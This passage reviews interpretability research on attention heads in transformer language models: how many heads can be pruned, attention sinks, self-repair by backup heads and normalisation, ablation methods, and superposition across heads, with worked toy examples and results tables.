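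In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal and colleagues repeated the stepwise procedure on a much larger model, Meta's open OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters. They tested it with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed. On two tasks without worked examples, accuracy was higher with 70% of the heads removed than with all of them. Such gains are a reason to be cautious about accuracy as a measure, since a model that does poorly on a task has little accuracy to lose. The full model already scored low on another task, MultiRC.

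A highly specialized model could also produce the 70% figure, because Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task and each number of examples. If a model divided its heads equally among ten tasks, with no head serving two of them, 90% of the heads would be removable for any one task, although none would be redundant. To distinguish such a model from one with many surplus heads, researchers have to remove a single set of heads and test the model on every task.

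### Heads that attend to the first token

Since a head must always attend to something, many heads with nothing useful to read attend to the first token, usually a marker that opens the text. Its value vector is often close to zero. If a head gives 95% of its attention to such a token, its output is roughly

r = 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · v̄ = 0.05 v̄

where v̄ is the weighted average of the values at the other tokens. The head writes a twentieth of what it would write if it ignored the marker. A token that draws attention in this way is an attention sink.

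Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks in small language models too, and even on random sequences of tokens. They identified sinks by checking whether a head's average attention to the first token exceeded a threshold. The sinks appear only after a certain amount of training, and a lower learning rate delays and weakens them.

Attending to the first token does not make a head dispensable, however. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 14 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They zeroed every head that met a given criterion for being idle, choosing the heads afresh for each question, and looked for the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. That share averaged 4.61% when they chose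 heads by attention to the first token and 12.18% with the best of eleven other criteria. The most reliable criterion was the average length of a head's output vector relative to the other heads in its layer. The difference was very large in OLMo-2 7B Instruct, where first-token attention identified 1.46% of the heads and output length identified 19.54%.

Estimates of how many heads are idle vary widely with the criterion, even for a single model. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 46% of heads count as sink heads at a threshold of 80% of attention, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). *When Attention Collapses* (2024) found that about half of the heads in the closely related Llama 3 8B have an attention matrix with a rank near one, so every position attends in almost the same way. Yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 17.1% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B within their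 tolerance, and only 8.6% when they chose heads by first-token attention. Most of the heads that look idle from their attention patterns must therefore contribute to the model's output, at least as a group.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the first-token criterion in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They removed the heads with the highest average attention to the first token, except in the first and last layers, and used the same set for all tests. Sparing the first layer protects the indispensable sink head that Bair and colleagues found there in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

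| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 7.7 | 20.6 |

Average accuracy held up well, but Llama's perplexity rose to 2.7 times its original value. The average also includes a fall on MMLU from 65.3% to 52.4%. Sok and colleagues compared their method with an older one, which did less damage to Llama's perplexity, raising it only to 10.8, but more damage to its average accuracy, which fell to 57.2%.

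Sok and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time. Removing any single head with high first-token attention left MMLU accuracy near its baseline, while removing a quarter of Llama's heads together lowered it by 12.9 points. Some of those heads may duplicate one another, so that accuracy falls only when all the copies are removed. But 256 heads that each contributed 0.05 points independently would produce about the same total, and 0.05 points is too small to notice in a single ablation. Measuring the loss in logits after removing 32, 64 and 128 of the heads would help separate the two explanations. The loss should grow roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed if they contribute independently, but start small and become much larger later if they are interchangeable.

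A head can also be idle on one kind of text and active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which the harm from zeroing a head in Llama 2 7B depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Sandoval-Segura's team saw a similar dependence in OLMo-2 7B Instruct when they set the threshold so that 15% of heads counted as sink heads. On MMLU, these heads were mainly in later layers and made up over 60% of layer 23, the highest share of any layer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they made up over half of layer 3. Classifying heads by output length gave much more consistent results across the tests.

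A head that is highly selective for one kind of meaning would be idle most of the time. For example, a head that handles only colours would be idle on a page about tax law. If a researcher looks for idle heads using texts that never mention colour, this head may be among the first removed, and removing it will not lower the benchmark score.

### Does the removable share grow with size?

The older results suggest that larger models may be able to lose a larger fraction of their heads, but they don't isolate the effect of size. The fraction was 20% in a translation model, 40% in BERT and 70% in OPT-66B. These models also differ in architecture, training and tasks, and none of the figures comes from pruning one family of models at several sizes.

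More closely matched comparisons give the claim little support. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) pruned two small image classifiers, one with twice as many heads per layer as the other. The smaller could lose 2 of its 8 heads and the larger 4 of its 16, 25% in each case, with only a marginal drop in performance. These networks are tiny, but they differ in the number of heads without most of the other changes that come with scale.

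Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5. Using the best criterion for each size, they could zero 14.4% of heads at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.6% at 1.5 billion, 8.8% at 3 billion, 7.5% at 7 billion and 11.0% at 14 billion, which shows no steady trend. The 14B model differed from the others in how first-token attention and most other measures were distributed over its heads, and the researchers suggest that larger models may specialise their heads differently. One model is weak evidence for this, especially as nobody outside Alibaba knows how many tokens each size was trained on.

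The removable share can also vary greatly between models with the same number of heads. In *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data*, García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2024) trained three translation models called PLUME, which each have 18 layers of 8 heads and differ mainly in vocabulary size. The researchers measured how much each layer attended to the prompt during translation, and switched off all the heads in the layers that attended to it least. They counted how many heads they could mask before losing 2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The unpruned models average about 30 points on language pairs they were trained on.

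| Vocabulary | Average heads masked | Reported share | Range over 15 translation directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 56.5 | 41.56% | 24 to 64 |
| 128,000 tokens | 67.2 | 49.41% | 0 to 104 |
| 256,000 tokens | 88 | 64.7% | 88 in every direction |

The reported shares imply a total of 136 heads. The architecture has 144, which would make the shares 39.3%, 46.7% and 61.1%, still a large increase. The models grow slightly with vocabulary, from 2.24 to 2.51 billion parameters between the second and the third, but the added parameters are in the word embedding table. Anyone comparing the models by parameter count alone would attribute the increase in shares to size.

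Vocabulary may not be the whole cause, because the number of removable heads also varied with the language pair. The middle model could lose 104 heads when translating from Spanish to Catalan but none from French to Portuguese. There is only one model per vocabulary, so differences between training runs could also account for part of the trend. The method removes whole layers, so it provides little evidence about individual heads. In the smallest model, it kept layers 5, 6, 10 and 11, where the heads attend only to the opening marker. Sok and colleagues would have removed such heads first. If these heads really are idle, García Gilabert and colleagues could have pruned even more.

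Removing the same share of heads from two models may also damage them unequally, because the removed heads can contribute different amounts. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, controlled for this in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the text and compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. On this one task, the output of the 410-million-parameter model did not suffer at all, while that of the 12-billion-parameter model fell by about 0.38 logits because its other components compensated for less of the damage.

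The best evidence that surplus grows with model size comes from first-token attention in the Llama 3.1 family. The first three columns below follow *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, which used 170 prompts and an 80% threshold. The last column is the number of heads left over.

| Model | Heads | Sink heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
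| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

The share of sink heads rises steeply between 8 and 70 billion parameters and slowly after that. First-token attention greatly overstates how many heads can be removed from the 8B model, so it is probably not a reliable measure for the larger models either. Even if every sink head were idle, the 405B model would still have over six times as many active heads as the 8B model. The number of specialised heads could therefore grow even as the share of idle heads rises, although a search that samples heads at random would find specialised ones less often.

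## How other heads compensate when one is removed

When researchers ablate a head, the output of a duplicate head stays the same, while the output of a compensating component changes. Researchers distinguish the two by comparing the other components' outputs before and after the ablation, which requires two measures of a component's effect.

### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of a head is its own contribution to the score of the right answer. Let h be the vector that the head writes at the last position, u the unembedding row for the right next token, and S the factor by which the model divides the residual stream just before unembedding. Then

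direct effect = (u · h) / S

This ignores anything that later components do with h. The total effect is the fall in the right token's logit when the researcher ablates the head and lets the rest of the model respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as the gap between them:

compensation = direct effect − total effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. This assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, which is roughly true on average for resample ablation. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, later components depended on the head's output and did worse without it.

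In the invented cases below, a researcher ablates head A, which has a direct effect of 1 logit. The second and third columns give the direct effect of another component, B.

| Role of B | B before | B after | Total effect of A | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup for A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Suppressor of A's answer | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When head A is removed, the duplicate head does not compensate. The backup head and the suppressor head produce the same total effect, but only the backup can supply the answer. The suppressor only subtracts from A's output, so it has nothing to subtract once A is gone.

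### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads while working out how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, indirect object identification, is to predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this behaviour to 26 heads, which work in three steps:

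1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. Induction heads send the same signal by another route, with the help of heads that attend to the previous token.
2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this signal and change the queries of the name mover heads, so that these attend less to "John".
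3. The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced only each head's direct contribution to the logits, using its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) made the largest positive contributions. On average, the name movers gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To test whether the heads copy names, they passed the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the name they attend to.

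When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the name movers, several heads that normally do little to move "Mary" to the output began to do so. They called these backup name mover heads. Rushing and Nanda later observed that the backups do copy names on other kinds of text, so the ablation does not create the ability. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the earlier name movers read, the backups began copying the name. The backups can evidently copy it from the same input, but changes to the residual stream between the name movers and the backups normally stop them.

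Rushing and Nanda speculate that an earlier component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy the name does so and marks the copying as done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is still there when a later head reads the residual stream. This explanation does not seem to hold for every kind of head, since induction heads and previous-token heads do not appear to have such backups.

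### Compensation outside this circuit

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer.

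McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, they ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed more. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Several later feed-forward blocks had been lowering the answer's score and now lowered it less. The researchers called the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They were surprised to find it in a model trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards backups. Because they ablated whole layers, their experiments do not identify which heads compensate.

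Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in models from several families on ordinary text, mostly with resample ablation. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect, which means the rest of the model compensated for their removal, though usually only in part. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted what ablation would do to it, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

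Part of this repair involves no other head or feed-forward block. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head with direct effect d, the right token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · d

Suppose the logit is 15, d is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% and treat the average as a rough estimate.

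Rescaling matters less when the score is a difference between two logits. In the same example, it would add only 0.08 to a lead of 4 logits. This probably helps explain why normalisation contributed so little when Gupta and colleagues measured the lead of one name over another in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. After they ablated ten name-retrieving heads, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of that lead. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppress the predicted name, which suppressed it less after the ablation, 0.51 came from other heads and feed-forward blocks, and about 0.14 came from normalisation.

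A single neuron in a feed-forward block can also do much of the repair. In Llama 7B, whose feed-forward blocks each have 11,008 neurons, Rushing and Nanda found that the most helpful neuron in the last block often restored at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect. Many of these neurons lowered the right answer's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, like the suppressor in the table. The most helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

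### How much of the effect comes from the ablation

The size of the compensation depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation can change the length of the residual stream more than other methods. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on every token examined under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For a head in that model's last layer, only the final normalisation can compensate, because attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel there. Setting such a head to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

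Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all three methods disturb a component by an amount that the researcher does not control. They work with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. Let a be a component's activation on one statement and m the midpoint between its activations on the two. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

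λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes its information about which statement it has read, and −1 replaces its activation with the one from the other statement. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −4, which makes the component signal "false" four times as strongly as the false statement does. On the false statement, the dose is +4, so zeroing amplifies the signal it was meant to delete. Replacing the activation with the mean, 4, gives a dose of 0 here, but in real data the average over many statements rarely equals the midpoint of each pair. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which other input the activation comes from, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

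Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons and measured how strongly each of 81 later components, all smaller than a head, supported the right verdict. For 68 of them, the support changed with the dose roughly in a straight line:

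support(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 components, so their support rose as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the support at doses in between. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation reduces this opposition rather than switching the components on.

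But a straight line with a negative slope fits both the suppressor and the backup in the table above. For the suppressor, own = 0 and γ = −0.7, so the support goes from −0.7 in the intact model to 0 when the signal is removed. For the backup, own = 0.7 and the slope is the same, so the support rises from 0 to 0.7. Only own, the support that remains at a dose of 0, shows whether the answer is available elsewhere.

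Compensation is weak evidence that a model stores a concept twice. The score can also recover because a head that was suppressing the answer now suppresses it less, or because layer normalization rescales the residual stream, and neither requires a second copy. Backup name movers show that several heads can perform the same operation, but the name they copy comes from the prompt and is not stored in the heads. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later attention layer replaced the information lost when an earlier one was ablated, or only replaced the earlier layer's effect on the answer. Measuring direct effects is not enough to settle this, because it leaves out anything a head passes to later components. For example, an early colour head might have no direct effect on the output "blue" but still supply information that later heads need to produce it.

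### Compensation in larger models

Earlier studies found compensation in models of many sizes, but they did not remove comparable contributions from each model. Gupta and colleagues, who used matched Pythia models, came closest to isolating the effect of size. In one experiment, they zeroed enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model. They repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at their normal outputs, then with two suppressing heads frozen as well. The table shows how much the correct name's lead fell, so a negative number means the model did better after the ablation.

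| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Backups frozen | Backups and suppressors frozen | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 34 |

The three smaller models compensated fully, while the three larger ones restored between a third and a half of what they lost. Compensation drops between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than declining steadily with size. Backup heads still help in the larger models, since freezing them increases the loss at every size. It also takes many more heads to account for most of the helpful response at 12 billion parameters than at 410 million. Other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel part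 of this help, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested that.

The smaller models do not all compensate in the same way. In the 410M model, most of the restored score came from suppressors. They subtract about 1.1 logits when the model is intact, compared with only about 0.2 in the 12B model, so they can restore a lot of the score by subtracting less. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of the compensation came from other heads. Gupta and colleagues also repeated part of the analysis on Meta's OPT models, where suppressors again offset a smaller share of the damage as model size increased.

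If other tasks behave like this one, compensation is more likely to make a specialised head hard to detect in a small model than in a large one. It could then explain why ablating word-sense heads had so little effect on the 410-million-parameter model in *Start Making Sense(s)*, but it would be a weaker explanation for a similar result in a 12-billion-parameter model. The evidence comes from a single name-copying task, with one training run per model size. Depth, width and head count also differ across the Pythia models.

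### The same task in three models of similar size

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the head types of GPT-2 small's circuit in two ordinary transformers (Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B) and a mixture of experts (OLMoE 1B-7B). Each model uses about 1 billion parameters per token. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns and mean-ablated them in groups, but did not look for backup heads.

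All three models have heads with the attention patterns of name movers and S-inhibition heads, but they differ in which group of heads lowers accuracy most when ablated. In Pythia, it was the heads that attend to the previous token (82 percentage points). In OLMo, it was the S-inhibition heads (32 points), and in OLMoE, it was the name movers (18 points). Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the correct name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

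Xu concludes that GPT-2 small cannot do the task, reporting that the model prefers the right name in only 57% of cases and predicts it outright in 13%. But Wang and colleagues found that the model prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts are nearly the same, so Xu's test of GPT-2 small probably contains an error. Xu's figure for Pythia 1B looks sound, since Gupta's team also finds that this model almost always prefers the right name.

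In Pythia 1B, ablating five name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu infers that these heads merely correlate with the task, because earlier layers have already computed the answer. Compensation by other heads could also explain the gain. When Gupta and colleagues ablated name-retrieving heads in this model, the right name's lead also grew, but it shrank by 0.82 logits once they froze one backup head and two suppressors. In Xu's experiments, ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while ablating them together with the name movers lowered it by 53 and made the wrong name more likely than the right one. This suggests that the name movers do contribute to the answer, even though ablating them alone does not show it.

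## Concepts spread over several heads, and heads that carry several concepts

A head can be very important to a model without matching any single concept. Superposition would produce such heads. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it works when each feature is rarely present, but it causes interference, in which one feature disturbs the signal for another. If superposition also occurs in attention, several heads compute one feature jointly, and each of those heads also helps compute others.

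### Two heads and three features

Suppose two heads have to signal whether a text mentions a colour, a country or a month. To keep the example small, let each head write a single number, h₁ or h₂. A later feed-forward block turns the two numbers into three scores and sets negative scores to zero:

colour = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

country = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

month = max(0, h₂ − h₁)

| Text mentions | h₁ | h₂ | Colour score | Country score | Month score |
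|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A country | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A month | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Head 1 writes the same number for colours and countries, and head 2 writes the same number for colours and months. Neither head represents a single concept, but together they separate all three. When a text mentions both a country and a month, the outputs cancel and both scores fall to zero, so the scheme works well only if such texts are rare.

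If head 1 is set to zero, a colour and a month each produce a colour score of 1 and a month score of 1, so the model can't tell them apart. The score for a country drops from 2 to 1. Without head 2, the model confuses colours with countries, and the month score halves. Ablating either head damages all three concepts, so neither is redundant. If the heads were duplicates, doubling the output of the remaining one would repair the damage. Here, doubling head 2 would raise the colour and month scores equally, so the model would still confuse colours with months.

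When a colour is present, the colour score leads the others by 2, and removing either head or both eliminates that lead. The interaction, which is the effect of removing both heads minus the effects of removing each one alone, is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, compared with 0 for the halved copies. A negative interaction does not prove superposition, because a head that only passes on another head's output would also produce one.

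Colour is still localized in this model, but in a direction rather than a head. If h₁ and h₂ are coordinates in a plane, colours lie in the direction (1, 1). Removing only that direction turns the output for colours into (0, 0) and leaves the outputs for countries and months unchanged. Countries and months are harder to separate because they point in opposite directions along one line, so removing that line removes both.

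### Toy models of attention

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary notes, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe training one-layer transformers on rules called skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram makes a certain next word more likely when one specific word is current and another appeared earlier. For instance, if "Paris" appeared earlier, "France" might be more likely after "in", and "Louvre" after "the".

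One head cannot follow both rules, because when it attends to "Paris", it writes a fixed vector computed from "Paris", scaled by the attention weight. The current word can change the weight but not the vector's direction. When the data contained more of these conflicting rules than the model had heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. Jermyn and colleagues advise caution in studying any head in isolation, since seeing only part of such a rule can mislead.

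A second experiment, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), resembles the worked example more closely. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly made up five "true" heads, each with its own random attention patterns and fixed weights for what it moves. They then trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the five. The mixture weights formed a regular geometric pattern like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This tended to happen only when most of each true head's value and output weights were zero. If that carries over to language models, heads that move one narrow kind of information, as semantic heads do, would be more prone to superposition than heads that copy whatever they read.

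The experiment shows that attention can store features this way but leaves open whether language models do. The model was given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys.

### Heads with several functions

To look for features in a real model, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the vectors r¹, r² and so on from all the heads in a layer into one long vector z. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each input from a few of them:

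z ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero on any given token. Each direction is a candidate feature. Because z is a chain of head outputs, every dᵢ divides into one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head k in feature i = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

In the worked example, each head would have a share of one half in every feature.

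Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. Replacing a layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction avoided between 76% and 99% of the increase in loss that zero ablation would cause, depending on the layer. They judged 80% of a random sample of features to be interpretable. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. Heads in layers 4 to 9 had the most features related to meaning, such as phrases about reasoning or about time and distance. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they perform at least two different tasks.

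One of these heads, L10H2, appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and to help complete web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, they ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating L10H2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

The same features also distinguished two heads that had looked redundant. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but L5H1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat. Its average attention to the token that induction would copy rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once two tokens repeat, while L5H5 already reaches 0.7 after one. On natural text, shortening the repeated stretch to one token cut L5H1's average attention from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5 still averaged 0.43. A test with short repeats would therefore make L5H1 look unnecessary.

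The 90% figure is a rough estimate. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prove that a head has a single function, and they excluded a head if even one of ten features seemed unrelated to the others. Features that look unrelated can also be instances of one broader function. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, that helps to pick the answer to multiple-choice questions but also works on sentiment classification and dialogue. Different features are active in each task, but the head always attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single function, though they have examined only a handful of examples.

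One head in Haiku 3.5 has unrelated functions. It attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from a line break to an earlier line break, which helps the model keep track of line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours.

Luger and colleagues point out that such a head need not involve superposition. A neuron writes along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need other neurons to distinguish them. A head writes a vector with many dimensions, so it can put colours along one direction and countries along another, and later components can distinguish them from that head's output alone. The worked example ruled this out by allowing each head only one number. A colour head that also handles countries may therefore fail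 a specificity test even though its two functions are cleanly separate inside it.

A third head in Haiku 3.5 comes close to semantic specialization, because it attends mostly between words for places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This follows from the head's weights, which give its query for a country an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with its keys for that country's cities and close to zero with its keys for other cities. Much of the ordinary text on which the head is active does not fit this pattern, so testing only the invented sentences would have made the head look more specialized. The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places.

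### Features that draw on several heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the heads of a layer with thousands of smaller units, which they call Lorsa heads. Each unit has attention weights aᵢⱼ like an ordinary head, but it reads one number from each token and writes along one direction:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (w_V · xⱼ), output = zᵢ w_O

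At every token, only the units with the largest z contribute. The researchers train the units to reproduce the output of the original layer.

| Per layer | Original heads | Lorsa units | Units active per token | Separate sets of query and key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

Some of the units are much more specific than any head described so far. Pythia-160M has units for Apple and its products, for Russian words, and for years of birth and death. In Llama 3.1 8B, some units attend from every later word in a passage to the words that set its topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or medication instructions.

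He and colleagues also estimated which original heads each unit came from by expressing each head's output as a combination of the units' outputs. They counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of each unit. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and the rest needed more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure of about 25% for units that draw on several heads, perhaps because it counts only those that need three or more. The result also depends on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as shared.

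In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea by training 100,000 features to reproduce the layers of an 18-layer transformer. In one version, each feature could move information along any weighted mixture of a layer's attention patterns. In the other, each feature had to use the pattern of a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between words with no apparent connection. The researchers regard this as moderate evidence for superposition. But the single-head restriction would also hurt performance if several heads moved the same feature on different occasions. In GPT-2 small, for example, L5H1 and L5H5 could both move the feature "the next word is 'board'", one after long repeats and the other after short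 ones. The feature would then draw on two heads that are each easy to interpret.

Features may also recur across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They chose these layers for having the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers might share fewer features.

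Luger and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *Progress on Attention*, were more cautious a year later. They suspect that some features are spread across heads but report "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. One Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M, which predicts a repeated "you", draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, but it would not qualify because both are recognisable induction heads on their own.

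These estimates don't establish whether sharing increases with model size. He et al. counted heads per unit only in Pythia-160M, and Kissane et al. inspected every head only in GPT-2 small. Sharing could increase or decrease in larger models. If they learn concepts faster than they gain heads, each head has to carry more concepts, but wider heads have more room to keep those concepts in separate directions. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes that a head can also fail because it has too few key dimensions.

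### Features that decide where a head attends

The methods above mostly explain what a head writes. Sparse autoencoders on outputs don't explain why a head attends to one word and not another, and the features of *Progress on Attention* reuse the original attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features.

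If the residual stream at position i is approximately a sum of feature directions, xᵢ ≈ Σₐ fₐ(i) dₐ, then the score between two positions becomes

qᵢ · kⱼ ≈ Σₐ Σ_b fₐ(i) f_b(j) (W_Q dₐ) · (W_K d_b)

Each term shows how much a feature at the current position and a feature at an earlier position together raise or lower the attention between the two positions. Luger and colleagues used these terms to study a head in Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. This head works like an ordinary induction head, except that it matches rhymes rather than identical words.

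The same calculation can reveal meaning that the attended word does not show. The head that handles places once attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", which a researcher classifying the head by the words it attends to would have counted as noise. But an earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

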